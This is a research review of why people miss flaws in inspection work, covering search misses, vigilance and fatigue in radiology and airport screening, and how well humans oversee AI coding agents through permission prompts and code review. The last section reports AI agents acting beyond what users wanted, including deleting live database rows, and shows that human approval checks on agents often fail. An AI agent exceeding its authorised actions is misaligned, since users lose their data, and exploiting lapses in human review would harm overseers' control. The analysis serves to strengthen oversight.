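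This looks like the low-prevalence effect within a single item. With AI output, though, a reviewer who has found one flaw may be wrong to assume that a second is unlikely. Mistakes often have a common cause, such as a misunderstood instruction, so one bug can be a sign that the code change has more bugs than most. A reviewer who thinks so should search longer after finding the first.

### Looking for more of the same

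In a study of chest X-rays that Adamo and colleagues describe, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In letter displays, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Stopping the search early can't explain a miss when the searcher looked straight at the target, so something must also make people worse at recognising or reporting what they see.

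The first find may change what people look for. A reviewer who has just found a missing security check may start looking for more missing checks and read past a wrong formula. Radiologists call this a perceptual set. The best evidence comes from a baggage-screening game with close to 100 kinds of banned item. Players missed the second item more often when it differed from the first than when the two shared a colour or category, as a gun and bullets do. They missed it least often when the two were identical.

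But players missed some second items even when both were of the same type, such as two pistols of the same kind. Fleck and colleagues also found the effect when both targets were equally faint letters. A bias towards similar targets can make the effect larger or smaller, but it can't be the whole cause, because it should help people find an identical second target.

In an X-ray study of patients with several injuries, radiologists lost less accuracy when both fractures were minor than when one was major. A major fracture may have led them to look for other major ones, or it may have taken up more of their attention. The study did not measure how similar the fractures looked, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

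### Attention and memory

The third explanation is that the first find occupies attention or memory that the searcher needs for the second. Just after people recognise one thing, they are briefly worse at recognising another, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* links some second misses to this effect. People were more likely to miss a target if their eyes reached it about 200 to 500 milliseconds after they had looked at the first. Such a brief effect can matter in a quick search for letters, but it hardly explains why a code reviewer misses a bug ten minutes after finding another.

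A load on memory could last longer, because people seem to remember where the first target was and what it looked like even when they no longer need to. When Cain and Mitroff removed each target from the display as soon as someone found it, people missed fewer second targets, though they still missed some.

In *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014) split one search into several. When a volunteer clicked on a target, the whole display disappeared and came back three to five displays later without that target. Volunteers then found the second target about as often as they found a target that had been alone from the start. The result was the same for baggage screeners from the US Transportation Security Administration.

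Cain and colleagues conclude that the break clears the first target from memory. This is plausible, but the break also starts a new search, so people who would have given up a few seconds after the first find must decide again when to stop. The experiment therefore shows that people can see the second target, but does not fully establish that holding the first in memory made them miss it.

Evidence from cluttered displays is harder to explain by early stopping. Adamo's team found that crowding a lone target with distractors made no difference, but crowding a second target made people miss it more often. This fits the idea that finding one target leaves less attention for a difficult second one. However, the team admits that the theory doesn't explain why people keep attending to a target they have already found.

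One proposed answer combines the three explanations. In this theory, a searcher keeps a mental template of what to look for. The first target found becomes the template, which draws attention to similar things and takes up memory until it fades. People who search longer give it more time to fade, so they miss less. Adamo and colleagues describe this theory as largely untested. It also doesn't account well for people who stop early only because they think they have finished, and the results with hidden faces suggest that there are many of them.

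Finding one abnormality may also make radiologists more reluctant to report others. In Berbaum's early X-ray studies, radiologists found fewer of the original abnormalities when a nodule was added, but raised about as many false alarms, which means that their sensitivity had fallen. In later studies with digital X-rays, both hits and false alarms fell, which suggests a higher criterion for reporting, as when targets are rare. Nobody knows why the pattern changed, though changes in viewing time do not seem to explain it.

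### Why the baseline matters

Researchers calculate the effect as the difference between how often people find a flaw when it is alone and how often they find it after finding another. These rates can differ even when finding the first flaw has no effect on the search for the second.

Suppose reviewers check 200 AI drafts, each with two flaws, A and B. They find each flaw 90% of the time in the half of the drafts that are easy and 50% of the time in the half that are hard. Finding one flaw doesn't affect whether they find the other. If each draft had only one flaw, reviewers would find it in 70% of the drafts on average.

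Reviewers find flaw A in 90 easy drafts and 50 hard ones. Of these 140 drafts, they also find flaw B in 106 (81 easy and 25 hard), or about 76%. Most of the drafts where they found flaw A are easy, which makes it look as if finding one flaw helped them find the other.

This can hide a real drop in detection. If finding flaw A lowered the chance of finding flaw B by six percentage points, to 84% in easy drafts and 44% in hard ones, reviewers would still find flaw B in about 70% of these 140 drafts. Reviewers find a lone flaw at about the same rate, so a researcher who compared the two rates would see no effect from finding flaw A. Differences between reviewers cause the same problem, since a careful reviewer is more likely than a careless one to find both flaws.

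How much this matters depends on whether the difficulty comes from the whole item or from the individual flaw. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) showed 22 people the same letter displays twice. When a display had one dark and one faint target, people missed the same target both times in 12.8% of displays, against 6.8% expected by chance. They missed one target the first time and the other the second time in 4.9%, close to the 4% expected by chance. If the difficulty came from the whole display, the second figure should also have been well above chance. So in letter searches, the difficulty seems to come from the individual letter. Code is probably different, because a tangled change makes every bug in it harder to find.

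A second bias works in the opposite direction and can create an effect where there is none. Laboratory studies usually count only the trials in which people found the obvious target first. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) point out in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* that this excludes trials in which the other target was easy enough to find first, while the baseline of lone targets still includes all the easy cases.

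They also worked out what rate to expect if finding one target has no influence on the other. Let P be the detection rate for a lone target, and r the share of double finds in which people found the other target first. The expected rate is

P × r / (P × r + 1 − P)

With P = 65% and r = 80%, this gives about 60%. A researcher who compared that with the 65% baseline would report a five-point loss that came entirely from the calculation. When Becker and colleagues applied their correction to two experiments of their own (59 students in total), effects that had been statistically significant disappeared. In data from Adamo's laboratory, the effect remained clear after the correction, though it fell by nearly half, from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.95.

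The formula assumes that the two targets are independent, so it removes the second bias but not the first. Hollingworth and colleagues used it as a check. They expected people who had found the obvious face first to detect 55% of the faint faces, but these people detected 46%. If some forests were harder to search than others, the expected rate should have been higher than 55%, and the true loss would have been larger than 9 percentage points.

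Older results are less certain. Becker and colleagues describe an X-ray study by Berbaum's team in which the effect was not significant across all cases, but became significant when the team counted only the 85% of cases where radiologists had reported the added abnormality. Most published papers do not give enough data to redo the calculation.

The baseline can also differ between groups of people. In *Great expectations*, two groups with different expectations about the search found both targets about equally often, in 56% and 53% of two-target displays. The groups still differed significantly in the calculated effect, which compares how often each group found a second target with how often it found a target that appeared alone.

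The safest comparison is the one Berbaum began with, which tests how often people find the same flaw in the same item with and without a second flaw added, counting every case. This avoids both biases, but it includes cases where people never found the added flaw or found it last. Including them hardly matters for estimating how many flaws get through, though it does matter for determining whether finding the first flaw caused people to miss the other.

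### Text and code

Missing a second flaw after finding the first does more harm in some kinds of AI review than in others. One dangerous part is enough reason to reject an agent's command, so it makes little difference if the user overlooks another. But a clinician who corrects the dose in an AI-drafted letter and then sends it also sends any errors they missed. In code review, the harm depends on what happens after the reviewer finds a bug. If the reviewer sends the whole change back and someone later reads all of it again, stopping at the first bug does no harm. If the agent fixes only that bug and the reviewer checks only the fix, any other bugs stay in the code.

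The effect occurs with written words, at least in a simple task. When people proofread lists of words for typing errors, finding one error made them more likely to miss another. They also searched faster after the first find and looked at the second error for less time, which suggests they were rushing. But a misspelt word looks wrong by itself, unlike a wrong dose in a fluent letter.

Reviewers of AI output also rarely know exactly what they are looking for. In *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, the effect appeared when people searched for specific objects, but not when they searched for anything in a category. "Anything wrong with this code" is a very broad category, so the effect might be weaker in AI review. However, people in the category search were right in no more than 60% of trials even with a single target, so the task may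 have been too hard to show a further loss.

The most relevant experiment used code written by people. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review a short change to a Java program. Nearly three quarters had at least three years of professional experience. The task had two versions, each with three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found the other similar bug and how many found the bug of a different kind.

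The comment on the first change was about a crash that happens when another part of the program passes in a missing value, which reviewers seldom check for. The comment on the second was about a wrong result in an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for.

| Bug left to find | Found by developers who saw the comment | Found by developers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| First change, same kind as in the comment | 62% | 12% |
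| First change, different kind | 67% | 82% |
| Second change, same kind as in the comment | 45% | 32% |
| Second change, different kind | 59% | 64% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The comment reminded developers of a kind of bug they would otherwise have ignored and did not significantly reduce their detection of other kinds. Spadini and colleagues see no reason to hide earlier comments from reviewers, a common practice at scientific journals.

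The evidence that the comment works as a reminder is convincing, but the evidence that it does no harm is weaker. In both code changes, developers who saw the comment were less likely to find the bug that differed from the one it described. Across both changes, 63% of them found that bug, compared with 71% of developers who did not see the comment. Because the sample was small, this result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger experiment would find at most a trivial effect. However, the loss in the forest pictures was only ten points, and Spadini and colleagues' experiment could easily have missed a loss of that size.

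The developers also learned of the first bug from the comment rather than finding it themselves. This makes the experiment a fair test of whether a known bug narrows what people look for. It is much weaker evidence about whether people feel they have done their job after finding a bug themselves, or about the effect of findings that a machine supplies.

Spadini and colleagues checked whether developers who found one bug were more or less likely to find a second, and saw no significant difference. But careful developers should be more likely to find each bug, so if finding one doesn't hinder the search for the next, developers who find one should tend to find the other. The absence of a clear link could mean that finding one bug didn't hinder the search, that it did and this cancelled the advantage of being careful, or that there were too few developers to tell.

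There seems to be no published test of subsequent search misses in fact-checking, or in AI-written documents or code with several flaws. Berbaum's method would suit one well. Researchers could take AI drafts that each contain a subtle false statement, add an obvious one to half of the copies, and compare how often reviewers catch the subtle one. If each person reviewed one draft, reliably detecting a drop of ten percentage points would require nearly 400 reviews of each version, compared with about 40 people per group in Spadini and colleagues' study.

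## What long sessions and tiredness do to detection

Reviewers may also miss flaws because they have been working for too long. *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press) recounts that psychologists began to study this decline, called the vigilance decrement, because of British airmen who searched radar screens for German submarines during the war. The airmen missed more submarines the longer they were on watch, even though they were trained and clearly motivated.

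The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and in 1948 he published the results of his clock test. Observers watched a pointer move around a dial in small jumps, about one per second, and had to report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. Detections fell by about 10% within half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15.

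Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, according to Klein and Feltmate. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

### Stricter, less able or not looking

Researchers still disagree about what gets worse during a long watch. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers adopt a stricter criterion, so they report fewer of the signals they are unsure about. The same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that sensitivity (d′) falls. A 1977 review of several dozen studies mostly supported Broadbent and Gregory. The criterion almost always became stricter, while d′ often stayed the same and, when it fell, dropped by about 20%.

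People adopt a stricter criterion partly because they learn how rare the targets are. Volunteers tend to start a session expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they discover their mistake. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supports this explanation. If it is right, part of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect developing during the session, and reviewers who already know how rare flaws are should show a smaller decrement.

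In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that measured sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the conditions. This seemed to strengthen the case that watchers lose some of their ability to detect signals. But many watchers raise almost no false alarms, which makes it hard to tell whether their sensitivity has fallen or they have become less willing to report a signal.

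Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For some volunteers, they mixed in words for other creatures, which people more easily mistook for targets, so there were enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers analyzed only the targets and these similar words, people's criterion became stricter over time but their sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate think this result is important but doesn't justify dismissing every reported loss of sensitivity, because Thomson and colleagues left out much of the older research.

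Watchers may also sometimes stop attending altogether, as when they look away, daydream or briefly fall asleep. They report nothing during such a lapse, so hits and false alarms fall in the same proportion. The formulas for d′ and the criterion treat every item as one the person considered, so the missing reports look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

Researchers can separate lapses from the other two causes by varying how obvious the targets are. A reviewer with a stricter criterion will miss more of the subtle flaws but should still catch a glaring one. A reviewer who daydreams a fifth of the time will miss about a fifth of even the most glaring flaws. One team using this method found evidence of all three changes during a long task. Other researchers applied it to a large study that had reported a loss of sensitivity, and found evidence of lapses instead.

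A break might stop a reviewer from daydreaming, but it won't teach them which weak signs of a flaw are worth reporting.

### The rate of events

How quickly items arrive also affects the decrement. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman played volunteers 15 or 30 sounds per minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which required remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but d′ fell only for people who compared loudness at the faster rate.

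This suggested that people lose sensitivity only when they have to compare items shown in quick succession with a standard held in memory. In the later pooled analysis, however, sensitivity also fell in many slower or simpler tasks, and a faster rate slightly reduced the predicted loss in some kinds of task. Still, National Academies Press describes the rate of events as probably the most important feature of the display. A faster rate makes people slower and less accurate even when the share of items that contain a target stays the same. Irregular timing worsens performance further, because people can no longer rest between items.

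Detection also improves the longer a target stays visible, up to about four seconds, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over a session when signals stay visible. Most AI output stays visible, so evidence from people inspecting lasting images is more relevant to AI review than evidence from radar or Mackworth's clock.

### A million mammograms

The strongest evidence against a vigilance decrement in such work comes from English breast screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women, which 360 experts had read as part of their normal work. The researchers counted how many women's mammograms an expert had read since their last break, meaning at least 20 minutes without entering a decision. They also used records of cancers that appeared within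 three years of screening to count many of the cancers the experts had missed.

The number of cancers found per thousand women and the hit rate did not change significantly over as many as 200 consecutive cases, which took most of the experts more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last rates is 28,400 recalls a year. The experts also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55.

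Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked whether the early cases looked more suspicious. Half of the data came from a trial in which two experts read the same list from opposite ends, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. The decline also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so it can't be due to cautious experts taking more breaks and therefore contributing mostly early cases.

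The study found no significant fall in detection. It is good evidence against a dramatic decline, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. For every five additional women, the estimated odds of finding a cancer were 0.998 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%.

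A stricter criterion would also produce a modest decline. The recall rates, minus the cancers found, imply that false alarms fell from about 3.9% to 2.5% of healthy women. In the standard model, an expert who caught 80% of cancers at the start and became that much stricter would catch about 74% at the end. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the real loss is smaller because the experts begin by recalling women with minimal signs of cancer, few of whom have it. They explain the results with the two-threshold model, in which a searcher demands more evidence and gives up sooner.

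### Mammograms in Norway

Norwegian data do show a small fall in the number of cancers found. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million mammogram readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. Two radiologists read each examination. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if one radiologist passed the examination, the other flagged it, and further tests confirmed cancer. The table gives their estimates by position in a batch, which ended when the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes.

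| Position in the batch | Cancers found per 1,000 readings | Cancers missed per 1,000 readings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4.0 | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| 100th | 3.8 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| 200th | 3.6 | 0.69 | 3.9% |
| 300th | 3.4 | 0.74 | 3.3% |

The radiologists found about a tenth fewer cancers at the 200th position than at the 10th. This is close to the 8% estimate from England, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. In both countries, the experts read faster and raised fewer false alarms as they went on.

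Radiologists probably did not miss all of the cancers that account for this fall. Between the 10th and 200th positions, detected cancers fell by 0.4 per 1,000 readings, but known misses rose by only 0.09, and the upward trend in misses was not statistically significant. Either both radiologists missed more of the later cancers, which these data would not show, or there were fewer cancers to find.

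There may have been fewer cancers to find later in the batch. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 in the first three positions, probably because colleagues had warned them about suspicious cases and they read those first. Backmann and colleagues left these positions out of their estimates, but similar sorting could have continued further into the batch. The English study was better protected against this problem because its researchers knew the intended order and excluded cases that experts had moved.

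### Longer sessions at the airport

Baggage screening allows a more direct test because researchers can compare people on different schedules. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) followed 41 officers at an international airport for four months. The researchers randomly assigned officers to the usual limit of about 20 minutes or to sessions of up to 60 minutes, which they could end early if they felt tired. The screening system sometimes added a picture of a weapon or other banned item to a real bag's X-ray, which let the researchers measure the hit rate.

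The officers with the longer limit caught 85.5% of these added items, and those with the usual limit caught 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when officers had to inspect many images per minute. As the session went on, officers sent fewer bags for a hand search and decided faster, much like the mammogram readers.

Buser and colleagues describe a similar result by Meuter and Lacherez at another airport. When officers inspected more than 5.4 images per minute, their hit rate was 94% at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At slower rates, the hit rate stayed stable. So half an hour of fast inspection may reduce detection more than an hour of slower inspection.

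But the four-month study is weaker evidence about a full hour of screening than its design suggests. The longer sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average, and officers who felt tired could leave, so those still working near the end may have been those coping best. The longer-session group had 22 officers, so the study could also have missed small effects. Differences between officers accounted for more than five times as much of the variation in hit rates as session time, workload, date and time of day combined, which suggests that choosing and training screeners matters more than shortening their sessions.

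### Why the clock and the clinic differ

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer several reasons why mammogram readers did not decline like Mackworth's observers. The readers decide how long to look at each image and when to rest, and the cancer stays on the screen while they look. They are also experts who want to prevent illness, whereas laboratory volunteers know that nobody will be hurt if they miss a target.

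The case for pacing is the most convincing because similar tasks have produced different results at different speeds. At both airports, officers missed more over time only when images came quickly. Laboratory studies of radiologists fit this pattern. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six of them and found the worst decline in a study where CT scans scrolled past at a fixed speed. The hit rate for lung nodules in that study fell by 41 percentage points over 100 scans.

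Over 100 ordinary chest X-rays, the hit rate fell by only eight points. There was no such decline in sessions of 50 mammograms, and in sessions of 27 the hit rate rose. But the CT scans also had far more images per case, and the mammogram sessions were shorter. None of these studies was designed to measure changes during a session, so they can't prove that fixed pacing caused the large decline.

Lack of motivation is a weaker explanation. Mackworth's research began with airmen who had strong reasons to find submarines and still missed them. A Royal Air Force report from 1944 found that detection dropped after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Equipment or pacing could explain the difference, but serious consequences do not seem to guarantee steady attention.

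Expertise might still help in another way, by making the search almost automatic. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, described by National Academies Press, people practised a search over several hundred trials until it took little deliberate effort. Their performance on it then stayed stable throughout a long session, while performance on more effortful searches declined. English mammogram readers must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image contains something abnormal. That first impression may guide the rest of the search and let them speed up without missing much.

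### Tired reviewers

Being tired after a day's work is different from having gone a long time without a break. Someone can start a fresh session at 6 p.m. and still be exhausted. In the English mammography data, even a short break partly reversed the fall in recalls, but there is little reason to expect ten minutes away from the screen to relieve the tiredness from eight hours of work.

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, had 40 radiologists and trainees judge the same 60 bone examinations before and after a day of reading images. Half of the examinations showed fractures. Accuracy fell from 0.885 before the workday to 0.852 after it. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen image with a fracture as more suspicious than a randomly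 chosen one without.

The area under the curve fell by 3.3 percentage points, or 3.7% of its starting value. People often describe this as a 4% loss, and Krupinski herself called it "on the order of 4%" in Diagnostic Imaging. The fall suggests that tired readers were less able to tell broken bones from intact ones, because a shift in criterion alone would not change this measure. It does not mean that they missed an extra 4% of fractures, since the area under the curve depends on false alarms as well as misses.

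The readers also had more trouble focusing their eyes at the end of the day and reported more fatigue and eye strain. HealthLeaders reports that their reading time did not change, although the researchers had expected them to compensate by taking longer over each case. Krupinski cautioned that the sample was only just large enough to detect the loss of accuracy.

Follow-up studies suggest that experience gives some protection against fatigue. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, describe a second experiment by Krupinski's team, in which 44 readers looked for lung nodules on CT scans. After a day's work, accuracy fell from 79% to 75% among trainees but did not fall significantly among fully qualified radiologists. In a third experiment, 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours detected major fractures as well as a rested group did. Because the two groups were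 made up of different people, this experiment was less likely to reveal a small loss of accuracy than one that tested the same people twice.

Working through the night seems to do more harm. Hanna and colleagues tested 12 radiologists and trainees on bone X-rays and found that accuracy was 0.926 during the day and 0.806 after an overnight shift. That 12-point drop is more than three times the one Krupinski's team found after a day's work. But Hanna's study was small, and lost sleep and long hours could both have contributed.

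Hospital records show a similar pattern. Hanna's team analysed 2.9 million examinations and found more major disagreements over how to interpret images after longer shifts, after heavier workloads and later in shifts. Another team found major disagreements in 2% of the reports that trainees wrote in the last two hours of long shifts, compared with 1% earlier. Part of this difference could come from the kinds of cases that arrive late in a shift, since a hospital may send urgent or complicated scans to whoever is on duty at night and leave simpler ones until morning.

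### Break rules

European airports limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, after which officers take a ten-minute break or do something else. British guidance on cervical screening recommended breaks every 10 to 15 minutes. European breast screening guidelines from 2006 warned that performance deteriorates after 30 to 40 minutes, but Backmann and colleagues note that this advice rests mainly on expert opinion. The basis for the airport limit is similarly weak, as Buser and colleagues could trace it only to a security expert's belief that it came from vigilance research.

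The available tests offer little support for such a short limit. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found no decline in performance when professional screeners worked for an hour in a simulation, whether or not they took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress, which is a reason to allow breaks even if they don't improve detection. In a separate experiment, novices performed similarly with two fixed break schedules and with spontaneous breaks.

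Breaks do not always prevent a decline in performance. *Face matching in a long task* reports that enforced rest failed to maintain people's accuracy at matching faces. This is harder to reconcile with Mackworth's finding that half an hour's rest restored performance, although the tasks differed. His clock test required people to catch a brief movement rather than compare two images.

Breaks can also lead to more false alarms. English mammogram readers recalled more women at the start of each session, and more after a long break than after a short one, without finding significantly more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting experts read up to 200 women's mammograms, or several such sessions in a row, without interruptions and with breaks when they choose. This seems reasonable for mammography if unnecessary recalls are a serious concern, but someone more worried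 about missed cancers might accept some extra false alarms to get a more cautious reader.

Backmann and colleagues instead suggest batches of about 60 to 70 women. Their results don't show when performance starts to decline, because their statistical model assumed a steady trend. Buser and colleagues favour extending the airport limit to 30 or 40 minutes. The officers in their study said that screening became difficult after about 39 minutes on average and that about 32 minutes was ideal. This modest extension fits the evidence, at least where officers work in a quiet room and can stop when tired.

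None of these findings shows that cervical screening needs fewer breaks. Reading cervical slides is a different task, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that mammography results apply elsewhere.

### Which kinds of AI review are similar?

Code review is much like reading mammograms: the code stays on the screen, and reviewers can usually work at their own pace, reread a passage or take a break. As a session goes on, they might therefore read faster and raise fewer objections, rather than suddenly become unable to recognise bugs. But reading faster could do more harm in code review, because a subtle bug can look normal until the reviewer works out what the code does, while an expert may sense at a glance that something is wrong with a mammogram.

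Watching an agent work live is much closer to Mackworth's clock. The agent sets the pace, its actions may scroll out of view, and the user has nothing to do until an action looks dangerous. If the user has only a few seconds to press a stop button, a brief lapse of attention can make them miss it. Making the agent wait for approval before risky actions would remove this time pressure, but the user's job would then be to answer prompts.

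Permission prompts have features of both. A prompt usually stays on the screen until the user answers, so the user has time to read it carefully. But the agent determines when prompts appear, and the user can't continue the task until they respond. When prompts arrive quickly, the user has a reason to hurry, like an airport officer with a queue of bags. When prompts are far apart, the user's other work may provide a break from checking, but each prompt interrupts that work.

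If users became less careful over successive permission prompts, that would not by itself establish a vigilance decrement, since they may also have come to expect dangerous commands to be rare. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some people 50 prompts in an hour and others the same 50 over several days. If both groups became equally careless, their expectations would be a more likely cause than the length of the session.

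Tiredness is probably a bigger concern for people who review AI output at the end of the day. A clinician may check drafted replies to patients after hours of appointments, and a programmer may put off reviewing an agent's changes until the evening. Krupinski's readers didn't slow down to compensate for being tired, so relying on reviewers to do so may be unwise. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that hospitals could schedule safety-critical tasks near the start of a shift, though they note that researchers have tested few such remedies. A clinic could have clinicians check drafts about medication in the morning and leave appointment reminders until later.

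## How well people catch flaws in the work of AI systems

Only a handful of studies have measured how often people catch flaws in AI work, rather than in X-rays or displays of letters. Researchers have to know which outputs are flawed, so they usually plant the flaws. Average catch rates in these studies range from about one in seven for dangerous commands to a little under half for wrong ratings of teaching videos. Researchers have found it much harder to learn why people missed the rest.

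### One dangerous command

The largest test comes from the August 2026 article in which Anthropic announced that an automated check, called auto mode, would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They answered permission prompts as they worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

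Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier, an AI model that judges each command in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

A miss rate of 86% is far above the 30% or 40% usual in laboratory searches for rare targets, even though the command was supposed to be obvious. A stricter criterion alone should not make people miss an obvious danger, so the most likely explanation is that most testers never read the prompt. If everyone who read it refused, only about one in seven testers read it.

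But some testers may have read the command and not minded. A command to delete a directory is much less alarming on a machine that exists only for a study than on your own computer. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they presumably wanted to finish the job. Still, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Asking the testers afterwards whether they remembered the command would have helped to settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone did.

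Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This could be a vigilance decrement or the low-prevalence effect. The design can't separate the two because each extra prompt adds both time at work and evidence that the commands are safe.

The decline could even be an artefact of where the dangerous command appeared, since Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose its position at random. If the command came after a set number of minutes, for instance, the testers who had gone through the most prompts by then would be those who clicked fastest, and the 5% would reflect haste rather than fatigue.

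Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers saw the command that late. If the catch rate stayed between 5% and 17% throughout, the number can't have been more than about 300, because a larger group would have pulled the overall average below 13.6%. The 5% figure would then be based on at most about 15 refusals, and possibly far fewer.

The company was arguing for its classifier, and the comparison may make the classifier look better than it is. The classifier works from a list of dangerous actions, so it is well suited to catching a command that is obviously dangerous. Real cases are often less clear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article about the same system, reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The article concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully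 reviews every action.

The comparison also leaves out the testers' false alarms. If they refused harmless prompts as often as ordinary users do, about 3% of the time, the formulas give a criterion of 1.5 and a sensitivity (d′) of only 0.8, compared with about 3.7 for the volunteers who searched pictures for tools. These numbers are not very reliable, though, because the formulas assume that people considered every item, which is in doubt here.

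The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, or 5%. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. So the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

The software developer Willison (2026), who is not involved with the product, found the result easy to believe and agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's other claim, that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. His assessment seems about right. The testers' 13.6% detection rate may not apply to people working on their own code, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most.

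### What approval rates can show

Figures from ordinary use can't replace a test with known flaws. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but nobody knows which commands were dangerous, so the rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approved.

Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. The earlier article reported a rate of 93%, so refusals seem to have fallen by more than half within months. Users may have grown careless, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of commands that trigger a prompt may have changed.

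Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything Claude puts in front of them, and the 97% isn't just general compliance. People have a reason to read a plan because it is written in prose and shapes the work that follows. However, users can reject a sound plan because they wanted something else, and nobody has counted the flawed plans they accepted. The rejection rate is therefore decent evidence that people read plans, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how well they catch flaws.

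Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the paid testers, these users had real work at stake. But they chose their own settings, and someone who works on live databases may prefer to approve commands by hand. That preference alone could produce a gap, however well they reviewed the commands. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under a standing permission, without any prompt.

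*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from code review. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents on public projects in 2025. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, and requests for changes fell by half.

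Yu and colleagues think that reviewers fell into a habit of approving, but their main argument isn't convincing. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, and argue that people who had simply come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely as before. But better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers comment when something is wrong, and the agents did receive updates during the study.

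Two other findings fit the idea of a habit better. Approvals correlated more strongly with the number of agent changes a person had reviewed than with the date. And on the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But better agents would also explain why only approvals of agents' work rose, and the effects of review count and date are hard to separate because both increase together. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so although the study can show that reviewers objected less, it can't show that they missed more flaws.

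The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that wait is probably time in a queue, so the increase is not clear evidence of more careful reading.

### Switching the prompts off

Many users respond to frequent permission prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Most of these rules are very broad. Some allow any command, and many more allow anything written in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly as permissive. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

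Dangerous commands that never trigger a prompt lower the share that people catch, and no test of attention will measure this effect. If half of the dangerous commands never trigger a prompt, and users refuse 13.6% of the rest, they stop about 7% of the total.

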